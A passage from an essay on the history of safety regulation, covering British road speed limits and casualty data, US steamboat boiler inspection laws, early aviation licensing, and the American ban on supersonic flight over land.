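The case for a serious loss is better for steam, because the Acts restricted light steam vehicles for the whole period from 1865 to 1896. Claude Johnson, an early motoring writer whom Brass Car Era quotes, blamed Britain's late start in cars on "the law which drove the steam coaches" of Hancock and Gurney off the roads. Tolls did hurt those coaches, but the red flag laws did not end them. They ran in the 1830s and had disappeared long before Parliament passed the first of the Locomotive Acts.

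British inventors kept building steam vehicles after 1865. The December 1895 issue of *The Autocar* mentions carriages from 1866, 1867, 1874 and 1878, along with Parkyns's tricycle of 1881. Yet by 1895 Britain still had no car manufacturer. In France, the Marquis de Dion and his partners built steam vehicles for about a decade, then turned to petrol after seeing Daimler's engines at an exhibition in Paris. In 1900 their firm made 1,200 petrol cars, more than the whole American output. If a British company had been able to sell steam tricycles from 1881, it might have made the same switch, with customers, workshops and experienced drivers already in place when the petrol engine arrived. This is the best argument that the laws did lasting harm, though it relies heavily on the history of one French firm.

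A British industry making light steam cars would probably not have survived without switching to another kind of engine. The American steam cars that sold well around 1900 depended on liquid fuel and a "flash" boiler, which turns water to steam almost at once. In an American trial in 1901, steam cars averaged 8.4 miles to a gallon of fuel, against 16.1 for petrol cars, and fuel cost perhaps three times as much in Europe as in America. By 1902, after Britain had been open to both kinds of car for six years, at least nine in ten cars on its roads had internal combustion engines.

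The 1896 Act did not relax the rules for heavy steam engines. An 1898 Act still required two people to drive or attend each engine and, except with steamrollers, a third to help anyone with horses. In 1903 magistrates convicted a man of breaking the two-mile-an-hour town limit while driving a government engine. He won his appeal, in *Cooper v Hawkins*, only because the engine belonged to the Crown. In 1916, Commercial Motor's *The Law of Locomotives* still explained the 1865 Act to owners of engines over five tons.

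The smoke condition was a further disadvantage for steam. A petrol lorry could meet it fairly easily, but a coal-burning steam wagon smoked whenever the driver put the wrong coal on the fire. As late as 1918, Commercial Motor reported a case that depended on whether steam wagons smoked only temporarily, since otherwise they would lose the protection of the 1896 Act. The law therefore favoured petrol vehicles over steam ones for two decades after the repeal, while the two were competing to carry Britain's goods by road.

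## When did speed limits on cars save lives?

The 12 mph limit that followed the 1896 repeal lasted seven years. The Motor Car Act 1903 raised it to 20 mph from January 1904 and introduced number plates and driving licences. Owners had to register each car with a local council. Anyone aged 17 or over could buy a licence for five shillings without taking a test. Parliament meant the Act to last three years, but the 20 mph limit stayed until the end of 1930.

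Motorists disagreed about whether to have any speed limit. John Scott Montagu supported one, and the chairman of the Automobile Club called him a traitor for it. In 1906 a majority of a Royal Commission recommended abolishing the limit. Part of the trouble was where the police enforced it. A peer complained in 1907 that policemen hid in hedges and ditches beside the most open roads rather than in villages, where people might be in danger.

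According to *To the Limit*, an online history of British speed limits, drivers universally ignored the 20 mph limit, and the Automobile Association started as a way to warn them about police traps. UK Parliament's *Look out in the blackout* recounts that in 1930 the transport minister, Herbert Morrison, told the Commons that probably none of its members obeyed the limit. He thought legislators had no right to enforce a rule they broke themselves.

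Despite the limit, the number of motor vehicles in Britain grew from about 145,000 in 1910 to nearly 2.3 million in 1930, according to figures a minister gave in Hansard in 1939. In its last years the limit probably did little for safety, because so few drivers obeyed it. It may have saved lives in its early years, but this can't be checked because national records of road deaths begin only in 1926.

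### Four years without a limit

Morrison argued that drivers would take any limit written into law as a reasonable speed. Even five miles an hour was dangerous, he said, "with some fool going round the corner on the wrong side". The Road Traffic Act 1930 therefore abolished the limit for cars and relied on the offences of dangerous, reckless and careless driving (listed in Grace's Guide). Buses kept a limit of 30 mph. The Act also made third-party insurance compulsory, and the government issued the first Highway Code in 1931. More than one party contributed to the Act, since Morrison thanked his predecessor from the previous government for much of the preparatory work (Hansard for 18 February 1930).

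The numbers of deaths and vehicles below come from the Department for Transport's *Reported Road Casualties Great Britain* (2013). The rates are approximate because the report rounds the number of vehicles to the nearest hundred thousand.

| Year | Limit for cars in towns | Road deaths | Pedestrian deaths | Motor vehicles | Deaths per 10,000 vehicles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1930 | 20 mph, widely ignored | 7,305 | 3,722 | 2.3 million | 32 |
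| 1931 | None | 6,691 | 3,467 | 2.2 million | 30 |
| 1934 | None | 7,343 | 3,529 | 2.4 million | 31 |
| 1935 | 30 mph from 18 March | 6,502 | 3,073 | 2.6 million | 25 |
| 1938 | 30 mph | 6,648 | 3,046 | 3.1 million | 21 |

Deaths fell by 614 in the first year without a limit, which seems to support Morrison. *To the Limit* says that accidents fell for two years, but in the same official series, recorded accidents rose from 157,000 in 1930 to 181,000 in 1931 and 184,000 in 1932. Some of that rise may be better reporting, because compulsory insurance gave injured people a new reason to report an accident.

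More than half of the fall in deaths was among motorcyclists, and there were slightly fewer vehicles on the road. In any case, abolishing a limit that drivers already ignored can't have changed their speed much. We can therefore learn little from the 1931 figures about what a limit would do if drivers obeyed it.

By 1934 deaths were back above the 1930 level. The historian Moran notes in *Crossing the Road in Britain, 1931-1976* that pedestrian deaths were still slightly lower than in 1930. The increase was among cyclists, whose deaths rose from 887 to 1,536. The series does not count bicycles, so we can't tell whether cycling had become more dangerous or just more common.

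### The case for 30 mph

In November 1933 the government let Oxford try a 30 mph limit. Over the next five months the police prosecuted 164 drivers there for speeding, two of them also for reckless driving. Sir W. Brass, an MP, took this to mean that the other 162 had not been driving dangerously.

I think Oliver Stanley, by then the transport minister, gave a good answer in the same April 1934 debate. He said the danger in towns came from the unexpected, such as a child running off the pavement or an errand boy swerving on his bicycle. At 20 or 30 mph a driver has a chance of saving such people from their own mistakes, but at 50 or 60 they are dead. Even if Brass was right about the 162 drivers, the limit could still be worth having, because a careful driver may still be going too fast to stop.

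The casualty figures supported Stanley. About half of those killed on the roads were pedestrians, and about three-quarters of those pedestrians died in built-up areas. The Road Traffic Act 1934 applied the 30 mph limit to built-up areas, which it defined by their street lighting, and left cars on the open road with no limit. An early version would have lifted the limit between midnight and 5 a.m., but Parliament dropped the exemption after heavy criticism. The limit was in force by 18 March 1935, according to the Solicitors Journal.

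### Did the 30 mph limit work?

Stanley's successor, Leslie Hore-Belisha, reported the first results on 22 May 1935 (Hansard). Over eight weeks, 153 fewer people had died than in the same weeks of 1934, a fall of 15.3 percent, although the number of licensed vehicles had grown by more than 12 percent. More than three-quarters of the reduction was in the police areas where the limit generally applied. Over the whole year, deaths fell by 841, or 11 percent, and deaths per vehicle fell by 18 percent.

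That is encouraging, but several other things changed at about the same time. The Department for Transport's *Calendar of events affecting road safety and traffic* lists the first pedestrian crossings, compulsory driving tests, and rules on safety glass and windscreen wipers in 1934 and 1935. Hore-Belisha also told the Commons in March that casualties were already falling in the weeks before the limit began (Hansard).

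We can rule out driving tests as the main cause of the spring improvement, because they became compulsory only on 1 June 1935 and applied to new drivers. Crossings are much harder to rule out. When an MP asked whether they deserved some of the credit, Hore-Belisha said he was "willing to distribute the credit in any way provided we achieve the results". In London deaths fell by 32 percent over nine weeks, about twice the national rate. This could be because of crossings, which Hore-Belisha admitted some other parts of the country had been slow to install, or because the limit covered far more of London's roads than of the countryside's.

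The early gains may also have made the limit look more effective than it was. The Auckland Star's *Road Death Toll* (1935) reports that 153 people died in one week of September 1935, compared with 159 in the same week a year before. But a single week is weak evidence, and the yearly totals stayed well below the 1934 level until the war.

A comparison between roads with and without the limit would be more useful than any of these totals. In November 1936 an MP asked whether accidents had fallen more in the 30 mph areas than elsewhere, and the government replied only "Yes, Sir" (Hansard). Even figures would not have separated the effect of the limit from that of the crossings, since both were in towns.

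Better evidence came from later studies by the Road Research Laboratory, a government body. In one experiment, police increased enforcement of the existing 30 mph limits on certain roads by as much as fourteen times. Injury accidents on those roads fell by 25 percent, according to a minister's answer in Hansard in 1966. The limits stayed the same, so the improvement came from the policing, which also reduced speeds. In an earlier survey around London, roads that received a speed limit for the first time had 19 percent fewer injury accidents than expected (Hansard, 7 February 1962).

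The Road Research Laboratory also studied the 70 mph limit that the government imposed in December 1965 on roads without a lower one. Its *Report on the 70 m.p.h. speed limit trial* found that cars slowed markedly on motorways, where casualties were about 20 percent below the expected number. On other main roads, drivers slowed only slightly and accident rates fell only a little. A new speed limit evidently does not help much unless drivers slow down. *Exploring the heterogeneity in impacts of 30 km/h speed interventions* (Ambros, Šípek and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that modern limits of about 19 mph reduce crashes more when engineers also redesign the streets to slow traffic than when they only put up signs.

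Taken together, this makes it likely that the 1935 limit saved lives, though nobody can say how many of the 841.

### How much difference does a little speed make?

A car's energy of motion grows with the square of its speed, and so does the distance it needs for braking. A faster driver is therefore more likely to hit someone and also hits them harder. In 1981 the Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson turned this into a formula now called the power model:

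Y₁ = Y₀ × (V₁ / V₀)^k

Here V₀ and V₁ are the average traffic speeds before and after a change, and Y₀ and Y₁ are the number of accidents before and after. Nilsson proposed an exponent k of 2 for all accidents causing injury, 3 for those causing death or serious injury, and 4 for fatal ones.

In *Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety* (2019), Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues tested the model on studies of changed speed limits and enforcement, using data at least partly from after 2000. Their best estimates of the exponent are 5.5 for deaths and 3.9 for injury accidents, both higher than Nilsson's.

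Suppose traffic on a town's main roads averages 30 mph and 100 people die there over some period. If the average speed falls by 5 percent, to 28.5 mph, the expected number of deaths falls to 100 × 0.95^5.5, or about 75. With Nilsson's exponent of 4, it falls to about 81.

The higher exponent rests on only 18 estimates, and Elvik and colleagues found signs that researchers may have been less likely to publish results in which lower speeds did not help. They fitted a second formula, in which the effect depends on how many kilometres an hour traffic slows by rather than the percentage. It fits the data about as well and gives roughly 82 deaths in the example. So I would trust a figure of about a fifth more than a quarter, particularly for the cars of the 1930s, which none of these data cover.

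A lower speed limit can substantially reduce deaths even when drivers only partly obey it. South Australia lowered its usual urban limit from 60 to 50 km/h. On one group of roads, average speed fell by much less, from 55.8 to 52.0 km/h, but deaths fell by 37 percent. The formula with an exponent of 5.5 predicts a 32 percent drop, though this is not an independent test because the South Australian study helped to set the exponent.

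### Thirty miles an hour and four

The 30 mph limit delayed drivers very little. Someone who would otherwise have driven through a town at 40 mph lost half a minute per mile. Evelyn Ellis's car, which averaged 10 mph in 1895, would have lost nine minutes per mile at the old 4 mph limit. Car use kept growing under the 30 mph limit, and by 1938 Britain had about 700,000 more motor vehicles than in 1934.

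The possible benefit was also much larger in 1935 than in 1895. The power model predicts a percentage reduction in deaths, and the half-dozen cars in Britain in 1895 caused almost none. The model was fitted to roads where traffic averaged about 30 mph or more, so its prediction that slowing traffic from 10 mph to 4 mph would prevent 99 percent of deaths shouldn't be used to defend the old limit.

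The 4 mph limit, written for heavy traction engines, was far too low for cars from the start. The 20 mph limit failed more gradually, as cars improved and drivers stopped taking it seriously. A limit that seems reasonable for one generation of machines can be useless or very burdensome for the next, so Parliament's decades of experience with cars before choosing 30 mph probably matter as much as the number itself.

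More than 58,000 people died on British roads between 1926, when national records began, and the end of 1934. Parliament could have seen the problem by 1930, when it abolished the old speed limit without setting a better one, because pedestrians already made up half of the dead. If the 30 mph limit accounted for even a third of the fall in deaths in 1935, about 280 more people died in each of the four years without it than would have died with it.

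## Did inspection and licensing make steamboats and early aircraft safer?

Britain tried to make road vehicles safer by slowing them down. The US Congress passed laws in 1838, 1852 and 1871 on how steamboat owners had to build, equip, test and staff their boats, but it never capped the boats' speed, even though captains raced one another for customers.

Steamboat inspection focused mainly on boilers. The historian Louis Hunter estimated that steamboat explosions killed about 3,270 people in the United States between 1816 and 1848. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) explains that most boilers exploded at or near a dock. The pump that fed water to the boilers ran off the main shaft, so it stopped whenever the boat did, while the crew kept the fires burning to have steam ready. The water level fell, exposing metal that the fire then heated and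 weakened. Many of the engineers in charge had served apprenticeships as short as three months.

The states acted first. *The Future Of An Explosion*, in Invention & Technology, reports that Alabama passed an inspection law in 1826, when 41 percent of all the steamboats ever built had already sunk or been destroyed. But a state could regulate only travel within its borders. A federal court refused to apply Louisiana's law to a boat running from New Orleans to Pittsburgh because the trip crossed the waters of ten states (Mashaw 2008, a legal scholar's history of the period).

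### The Act of 1838

In April 1838 the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati, killing 151 people, and Congress passed its first steamboat safety law that July. Owners had to have the hull inspected every year and the boilers every six months. The inspector had to find the boilers "fit for use", but Congress did not define fitness or require any test. Langlois and colleagues judge that even a careful visual inspection of a boiler was essentially useless without a pressure test.

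Local federal judges appointed the inspectors, though many judges lived far from the ports and knew little about the applicants. A boat's owner paid the inspector five dollars for the hull and five for the boilers. Since a boat passed through many districts, its owner could choose the most lenient inspector on the route, and a strict inspector lost business.

Congress also made crew members liable for manslaughter if their negligence killed someone, and it made an explosion evidence of negligence in a lawsuit. In the law's first ten years, prosecutors brought only eighteen cases and won nine, and six of the nine people convicted had their penalties wholly or partly cancelled. The Commissioner of Patents, who investigated in 1848, heard that the rule on negligence had driven responsible owners out of the business and left it to worse ones. The law also required crews to open the safety valve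 whenever the boat stopped, which may have caused explosions.

Congress could have written a better law with what engineers already knew. From 1831 to 1836 the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, used federal money to study why boilers burst, in part by blowing some up in a quarry. The institute showed that a boiler could explode without any sudden rise in pressure. It also drafted a bill that set minimum thicknesses for boiler plate and required a test at three times the normal working pressure. Congress left nearly all of the bill's technical rules out of the law it passed in 1838. Collingridge's dilemma does not explain this failure, since the danger and several remedies were known by then.

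### The Act of 1852

The second law was much more specific. The U.S. Congress set a maximum working pressure of 110 pounds per square inch for a standard new high-pressure boiler, 42 inches across and made of quarter-inch iron. Weaker boilers got lower limits. Every year an inspector had to fill the boiler with water and pump it up to one and a half times its permitted pressure. This is a fairly safe way to find a weak boiler, because cold water stores little energy under pressure, so a boiler that fails leaks or cracks instead of exploding.

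Owners also had to provide a water supply that worked while the boat was stopped. Inspectors could lock one safety valve away from the crew, and anyone who tampered with a valve risked a $200 fine and eighteen months in prison. Pilots and engineers on passenger boats needed a licence, which they had to renew each year and could lose for negligence.

The inspectors now received fixed salaries instead of fees from owners. If they refused to approve a boat, no other board could inspect it until the owner had fixed the faults. Nine supervising inspectors oversaw the local ones, heard appeals and met at least once a year to make rules. In 1856 the inspectors examined 1,122 steamers and licensed more than 2,500 pilots and nearly 3,000 engineers.

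Mashaw gives most of the credit to this organisation. The technical rules remained less sophisticated than those France had used since 1823, and Congress had halved the Franklin Institute's test pressure for no evident scientific reason. But the supervising inspectors could correct mistakes as they learned. They banned life preservers made of tin or filled with cork dust, and rejected a patented boiler guard even after its inventor got the Treasury to ask for a report on it. They did not win every argument about equipment. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes how working engineers resisted a different safety device that the Treasury had introduced.

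### Did fewer boilers explode?

Supporters of the law declared it a success almost immediately. One who had helped to promote it wrote to a magazine in 1853 that no passengers had died on the Mississippi and its tributaries in the seven months since it took effect on 1 January, compared with more than 500 deaths in the same months of 1852 (Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law*). In 1857 the inspectors reported 315 deaths on the western rivers in the five years since the law, compared with 1,571 in the five years before.

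The earlier total of 1,571 deaths came from newspapers, which probably exaggerated. In the late 1850s, newspapers reported nearly twice as many deaths as the inspectors did. If the earlier total is halved to correct for this, the fall is still about 60 percent.

In his 1966 essay "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power", the historian John G. Burke described steamboating as an unregulated industry that failed until the government learned to control it. Langlois and colleagues tested this account with better lists of explosions and with estimates of how far passengers and crew travelled. The rates below combine their yearly figures for the western rivers, excluding 1838 because the first Act passed partway through that year.

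| Years | Billion person-miles travelled | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1833–37 | 2.0 | 45 | 437 | 23 | 220 |
| 1839–43 | 3.9 | 39 | 316 | 10 | 81 |
| 1844–47 | 4.5 | 43 | 342 | 10 | 76 |
| 1848–52 | 8.5 | 69 | 899 | 8 | 106 |
| 1853–57 | 12.5 | 29 | 232 | 2.3 | 19 |
| 1858–60 | 8.3 | 18 | 346 | 2.2 | 42 |

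Langlois and colleagues conclude that travel was getting steadily safer well before 1852 and that the Act added a sharp further improvement. After accounting for the trend over time, the age of the boats and how crowded they were, they estimate that explosions per mile from 1853 on were about 65 percent lower than they would otherwise have been. The effect disappeared when they ran the model as if the law had begun in 1848 or 1850.

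Steamboat safety improved unevenly before 1852, with most of the improvement coming before 1840. Over the next twelve years explosions per mile fell only slightly, and deaths per mile were higher in 1848–52 than in 1839–43. This makes the sudden fall in 1853 harder to dismiss as a continuation of the earlier trend.

The first law, the 1838 Act, is harder to judge. Langlois and colleagues found that it had no statistically significant effect, though they did not print the estimate. Explosions per mile more than halved between 1838 and 1839, but only fourteen boilers exploded in 1838 and seven in 1839, so chance could account for much of the drop. Given how the inspectors worked, they are unlikely to have caused it.

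Better equipment also helped reduce explosions around the time of the 1852 law. Just before it passed, many boats adopted the "doctor pump", which kept feeding the boiler while the boat was docked. Glass water gauges became practical around 1850, and wrought iron replaced brittle cast iron for the ends of boilers. In 1849 the government printed 10,000 copies of a report explaining the Franklin Institute's findings, which had first appeared in an edition of only 500. Some of these changes would have reduced explosions without any law, but they spread over several years, while explosions fell from sixteen in 1852 to five in 1853. The Act also required good gauges and a reliable water supply, so part of the new equipment's benefit was due to the Act.

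Langlois and colleagues also projected the earlier trend forward, which implies about 131 explosions from 1853 to 1860, when 47 occurred. An average explosion in 1848–52 killed thirteen people, so 84 fewer explosions would mean about 1,100 fewer deaths. The number of lives saved by the Act may well be lower, because this estimate attributes the effects of everything that changed after 1852 to the Act. The gap also narrowed, from about 22 projected explosions and 5 actual ones in 1853 to 10 projected and 6 actual in 1860. If the trend had continued, boats without the law would eventually have become about as safe, but many more people would have died before then.

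### The *Sultana* and the Act of 1871

Deaths per mile more than doubled after 1857, even though explosions did not become more common. A few bad explosions on crowded boats caused the increase. The worst explosion happened after the years that Langlois and colleagues studied.

The steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi near Memphis on 27 April 1865. It was certified to carry 376 people but had more than 2,000 aboard, most of them Union soldiers just released from Confederate prison camps. Estimates of the death toll range from about 1,100 to 1,800. Even the lowest is nearly twice the 578 people killed by steamboat explosions on the western rivers from 1853 to 1860.

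The 1852 Act already covered much of what went wrong on the Sultana. A few days before the explosion, one of the boat's boilers leaked, and the captain accepted a quick patch instead of a full repair, during which he might have lost his passengers to another boat. The army was paying for each soldier carried, so he had good reason to hurry and to overload the boat. The Act required engineers to report dangerous defects and told local inspectors to check boats between the yearly inspections. Owners who overloaded a boat forfeited the fare and ten dollars for each extra passenger, but only if someone sued. This was a weak deterrent to a captain when the government that was supposed to inspect his boat was also paying him to carry soldiers.

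Better enforcement would have kept most of the soldiers off the *Sultana*. It might not have prevented the explosion, because investigators disagreed about whether the patch, low water or the design of the boilers was to blame. The boilers were a fairly new type that tended to clog in muddy water, and a yearly pressure test could easily miss a fault that built up between tests.

Officials had known about the weak enforcement for ten years. In 1855 a Treasury agent complained that the nine supervising inspectors applied the law differently in each district and answered to nobody. He wrote that "a body without a head is a monster," and that one with nine heads was too (Short (1922), in *Steamboat-Inspection Service*). Congress put one official in charge of the service in 1871.

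The 1871 law also covered tugs, ferries and freight boats, so it protected crews as well as passengers. It let the supervising inspectors make rules with the force of law, subject to the Treasury's approval. U.S. Congress' *An Act to provide for the better Security of Life on board* required a device, kept out of the crew's reach, that recorded every time the steam pressure went over the limit and by how much. An engineer could no longer exceed the limit between inspections without leaving a record.

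There are no figures like those for 1852 to show how many lives the 1871 Act saved. By then, collisions were a serious concern as well as boilers. Scientific American reported that collisions caused 308 of the 487 deaths on steamers in 1860. The inspectors had issued rules for boats passing one another, and in 1857 they printed 4,000 hand-signed copies for pilots, but avoiding collisions still depended on pilots following the rules in the dark.

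### Closing the sky, then certifying aircraft

The first British laws on flying restricted where aircraft could go, as the American ban on civil supersonic flight over land did much later. Parliament quickly passed the Aerial Navigation Act in June 1911, shortly before the coronation of George V, when huge crowds were expected in London. It let the Home Secretary close areas to aircraft to protect the public. A second Act in 1913 let him also close areas to defend the country, including the coast, and allowed officers to fire on aircraft that ignored a signal to land.

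Neither Act set any standard for pilots or aeroplanes. Closing an area to aircraft could protect the people on the ground, but it did not make a badly built aeroplane any less dangerous to its pilot. So few people flew in Britain before the First World War that there is no good way to tell whether the Acts prevented any deaths.

The Paris Convention of 1919 went much further. Its members agreed that each country controlled the air above its territory, and they required aircraft flying between them to be registered, carry a certificate of airworthiness and have licensed crews. A country could close areas for military reasons or public safety, but it had to apply the ban to its own private aircraft too. The United States signed the Convention but never ratified it, so for several more years an American needed no federal licence to fly passengers for money.

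### Why the aircraft industry asked for regulation

After the war, Americans could buy surplus army trainers cheaply. Many pilots flew them from town to town, performing stunts and selling rides. These aeroplanes undercut any new design that manufacturers offered, and their crashes frightened off customers and investors. An airworthiness rule would force the worst of them out of service. Manufacturers also wanted one national law before the states passed dozens of different ones.

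Insurers had reason to want licensing and inspection because they could not set a sensible premium without knowing whether a pilot was trained or whether the aeroplane had been inspected. A company that cannot get insurance has trouble borrowing money for aircraft.

Some steamboat owners had asked for licensed engineers in the 1850s for similar reasons. Langlois and colleagues suggest that licensing moved part of the cost of training and selecting engineers from the owners to the government and the engineers. It also stopped careless rivals from saving money by hiring unqualified men. An industry's support for a rule therefore does not prove that the rule is safe or wise, since established firms can gain from keeping others out. The aircraft firms that wanted to exclude the old trainers, however, had a good point about the danger.

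A comparison from 1924 suggests how much room there was for improvement. The Post Office, which trained its own airmail pilots and inspected its aeroplanes, had one death for roughly every 463,000 miles flown, while travelling commercial pilots had one for roughly every 13,500. The commercial pilots' death rate was more than thirty times higher, but inspection cannot explain the whole difference because stunt flying is more dangerous than carrying letters.

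Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in May 1926, and the Department of Commerce began to license pilots, certify aircraft, investigate accidents and set traffic rules. It also took charge of the airways, which were marked routes with light beacons, emergency landing fields and, later, radio signals. The Weather Bureau had to provide forecasts for pilots. The Act therefore combined restrictions with a public service.

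### Did the 1926 Act make flying safer?

The new rules did not make the airlines safe at once. In 1929, more than two years after they took effect, airlines had roughly one fatal accident for every million miles flown. Scheduled domestic airlines were much safer over the next decade, according to government figures.

| Year | Million passenger-miles | Passenger deaths | Deaths per billion passenger-miles |
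| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1930 | 84 | 24 | 290 |
| 1932 | 127 | 19 | 150 |
| 1934 | 188 | 17 | 90 |
| 1936 | 436 | 44 | 100 |
| 1938 | 558 | 25 | 45 |
| 1939 | 750 | 9 | 12 |

Per mile travelled, an airline passenger in 1930 was nearly three times as likely to die in a crash as a western steamboat traveller in 1848–52 was to die in a boiler explosion. By 1939 the airline passenger was safer than steamboat travellers had been even after the 1852 Act. The steamboat figures leave out collisions, fires and sinkings, so the airlines' real advantage in 1939 was larger. But a single crash could change the airline death rate sharply, and the rate rose again in 1940.

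It is much harder to say how much of this improvement came from the rules, because the airlines also replaced most of their aircraft during the same decade. The Boeing 247 of 1933 and the Douglas DC-3 of 1936 were all-metal, and either could keep flying if one of its two engines failed. Pilots also got two-way radio, better instruments and better forecasts.

Modern airliners still crashed repeatedly in bad weather during the winter of 1936–37, several of them into mountains. Better-built aircraft did not help pilots who didn't know where they were, so navigation and weather services probably deserve a good deal of the credit for the later improvement in safety.

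The rules also influenced aircraft design. In 1931 an airliner with a wooden wing broke up over Kansas, killing the football coach Knute Rockne and seven others. The Department of Commerce temporarily grounded aircraft of that type and required costly wing inspections. This gave airlines a strong reason to order metal aircraft, and one of those orders led to the DC-3. Manufacturers were already moving to metal, so the government probably sped up the change without causing it.

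In the steamboat case, a law took effect on a known date and explosions fell that year. Under the Air Commerce Act, inspectors, beacons, radio and forecasts reached different routes in different years, so we cannot separate their effects in the yearly totals. The best evidence for licensing and inspection is still the Post Office's record from before the Act, but the different kinds of flying distort that comparison. It is reasonable to believe that keeping untrained pilots and rotten aeroplanes away from paying passengers saved lives, but we cannot tell how many from these figures.

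### What happened to traffic?

Neither steamboats nor airliners had to wait for the other improvements before carrying passengers. Travel on the western rivers grew by 50 percent in the five years before the 1852 Act and by 38 percent in the next five. The cost of inspection may explain a little of that slowdown, but railways were also taking passengers from the rivers in those years. The supervising inspectors reported that some owners of boats exempt from the Act asked for inspections, though the inspectors had an interest in saying so.

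American airlines carried about 6,000 passengers in 1926, about 400,000 in 1930 and nearly 1.9 million in 1939. Government mail contracts paid for much of the early expansion, and Charles Lindbergh's 1927 flight across the Atlantic made flying fashionable. Licensing may also have helped by making insurance easier to get and passengers less afraid. At the least, it did not stop the industry from growing rapidly.

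## What did the ban on civil supersonic flight over land achieve?

The American rules of 1926 required pilots to be licensed and aircraft to be certified, but did not limit how fast airliners could fly. In 1973 the US government barred civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the country. Airlines did not carry passengers at that speed until 1976.

### Why the boom follows the aircraft

An aircraft creates pressure waves that travel at the speed of sound, known as Mach 1. When it flies faster than Mach 1, it outruns these waves, and they pile up into shock waves. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American civil flying, explains in *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) that shock waves form all along the aircraft and usually merge on the way down into two sudden jumps in pressure, one from the nose and one from the tail. People on the ground hear a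 crack like thunder.

A supersonic aircraft drags a cone of shock waves behind it for as long as it stays above Mach 1, much as a boat drags its wake. Everyone under the route hears a boom as the cone passes, though many people think the boom happens only once, when the aircraft "breaks the sound barrier". The boom is heard across a strip roughly a mile wide for every thousand feet of altitude, so the strip is about 50 miles wide for an aircraft at 50,000 feet.

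Engineers measure the jump in pressure, called overpressure, in pounds per square foot (psf). The boom from Concorde, the British and French supersonic airliner, was about 2 psf. That is only a thousandth of normal air pressure, but the pressure rises in a few milliseconds, and the suddenness startles people and rattles windows.

### Eight booms a day in Oklahoma City

In 1964 the FAA tested how people would react to living under a supersonic route. From February to the end of July, Air Force jets flew over Oklahoma City faster than sound about eight times a day, making 1,253 sonic booms in all. Most raised the air pressure by 1 to 2 pounds per square foot. The National Opinion Research Center interviewed nearly 3,000 residents three times during the tests.

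In the first round of the survey, about nine in ten respondents said they could learn to live with eight booms a day. By the last round, 27 percent said they could not. The booms also got stronger over the six months, so it is unclear from the survey how much of the change came from growing impatience and how much from louder booms. Residents made about 15,000 complaints, many of them about cracked plaster and broken windows, and the government rejected most of the claims for damage.

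The Oklahoma City test probably understated how much people would object to a permanent supersonic service. The FAA and the Air Force were large employers in the city, so many residents had reason to favor aviation. The jets did not fly at night, and residents knew the booms would stop in the summer.

By a rough calculation, eight Concordes a day flying between New York and Los Angeles would have affected a strip of about 120,000 square miles. At the average population density of the mainland United States in 1970, about 8 million people would have lived there. If they had reacted as people did in Oklahoma City, more than 2 million would have found the noise unacceptable. The flights would have saved about 800 passengers a day perhaps two and a half hours each.

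### A limit on speed

The FAA proposed a ban in 1970 and issued it in March 1973, prohibiting civil aircraft from exceeding Mach 1 over the United States without special authorisation. The FAA now says that public anger at its tests led to the ban, while Aerospace America, an industry magazine, traces it to complaints about booms from military aircraft. Both are right about the Oklahoma City tests, which the FAA ran using Air Force jets.

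The FAA wanted to protect people from sonic booms, and said in 1973 that it did not object to speed itself. But researchers could not tell it what level of boom was acceptable, and the technology for monitoring and controlling booms was poor. So it limited speed as a proxy for the harm, as some AI rules limit computing power. Speed was also easier to check, because a pilot can read the Mach number in the cockpit, whereas measuring the noise would have required microphones along the whole route.

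Speed was a good proxy for noise while nearly every aircraft that flew faster than sound also made a loud boom. But a designer who made the boom quieter gained nothing, because a silent aircraft flying at Mach 1.1 would have broken the rule just as a Concorde would.

Five years later, in 1978, the FAA did write a rule about the boom itself. Aircraft still out at sea were producing booms that reached the American coast, so the FAA required flights to and from American airports to keep their booms out of the country. An airliner could comply by slowing down far enough from shore, which was much easier than crossing a continent without a boom. Still, the rule shows that the FAA could regulate noise on the ground when it had a workable standard, even one that allowed no boom at all.

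### Did the ban hold back quieter aircraft?

In his 2025 order to repeal the ban, President Trump blamed the old rules for "stifling American ingenuity" (Federal Register, *Leading the World in Supersonic Flight*, 2025). The order gives no evidence for this, but the argument is plausible. CEI (2026), a free-market think tank, points out that the boom people hear depends on an aircraft's shape as well as its speed. By the early 1970s, researchers had worked out the theory of shaping an aircraft to soften its boom, but engineers did not confirm it in flight until 2003, when they tested a fighter with a reshaped nose. Companies would have had more reason to pay for that test earlier if the law had allowed quieter airliners to fly at supersonic speeds over land.

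The ban did allow experiments. An operator could apply for a special authorisation to exceed Mach 1, and one purpose of the arrangement was to let future aircraft show that they could fly without a boom reaching the ground. By mid-2026 the FAA had issued four:

- Scaled Composites, for SpaceShipOne, in 2003
- Gulfstream, for a business jet, in 2010
- Boom Supersonic, for its XB-1 test aircraft, in 2024
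- Hermeus, for an uncrewed aircraft, in 2026

The paperwork probably doesn't explain why there were so few, since the FAA puts the cost of an application at about $111,000, a small sum next to the cost of developing a supersonic aircraft. A bigger problem was that an authorisation covered only testing in a limited area, so a company that proved its aircraft was quiet would still have no right to sell tickets for supersonic flights from New York to Los Angeles.

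But supersonic airliners also had serious problems unrelated to the ban. On an Atlantic crossing, Concorde burned about as much fuel as a Boeing 747 carrying four times as many passengers. It was also very loud at take-off, and New York's airport authority kept it out until late 1977. Congress stopped paying for Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, two years before the ban. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy Concordes in January 1973, two months before the ban. Both airlines knew that the FAA had proposed it, so the dates don't prove that the ban was irrelevant, but they also had running costs to worry about.

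The Atlantic is a better test, because no rule stopped Concorde from flying supersonically over the ocean. Only fourteen Concordes ever entered airline service, and no manufacturer had a replacement ready when the last one retired in 2003. If supersonic travel had been a good business held back only by the ban, airlines should have wanted more aircraft for the ocean routes. The comparison isn't perfect, because without the ban manufacturers could also have sold aircraft for overland routes and spread their development costs over more sales.

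The Soviet Union let its supersonic airliner, the Tupolev Tu-144, carry passengers over land from Moscow to Alma-Ata. The service lasted about seven months. But the Tu-144 was so unreliable that its failure is weak evidence of how a better aircraft would have done.

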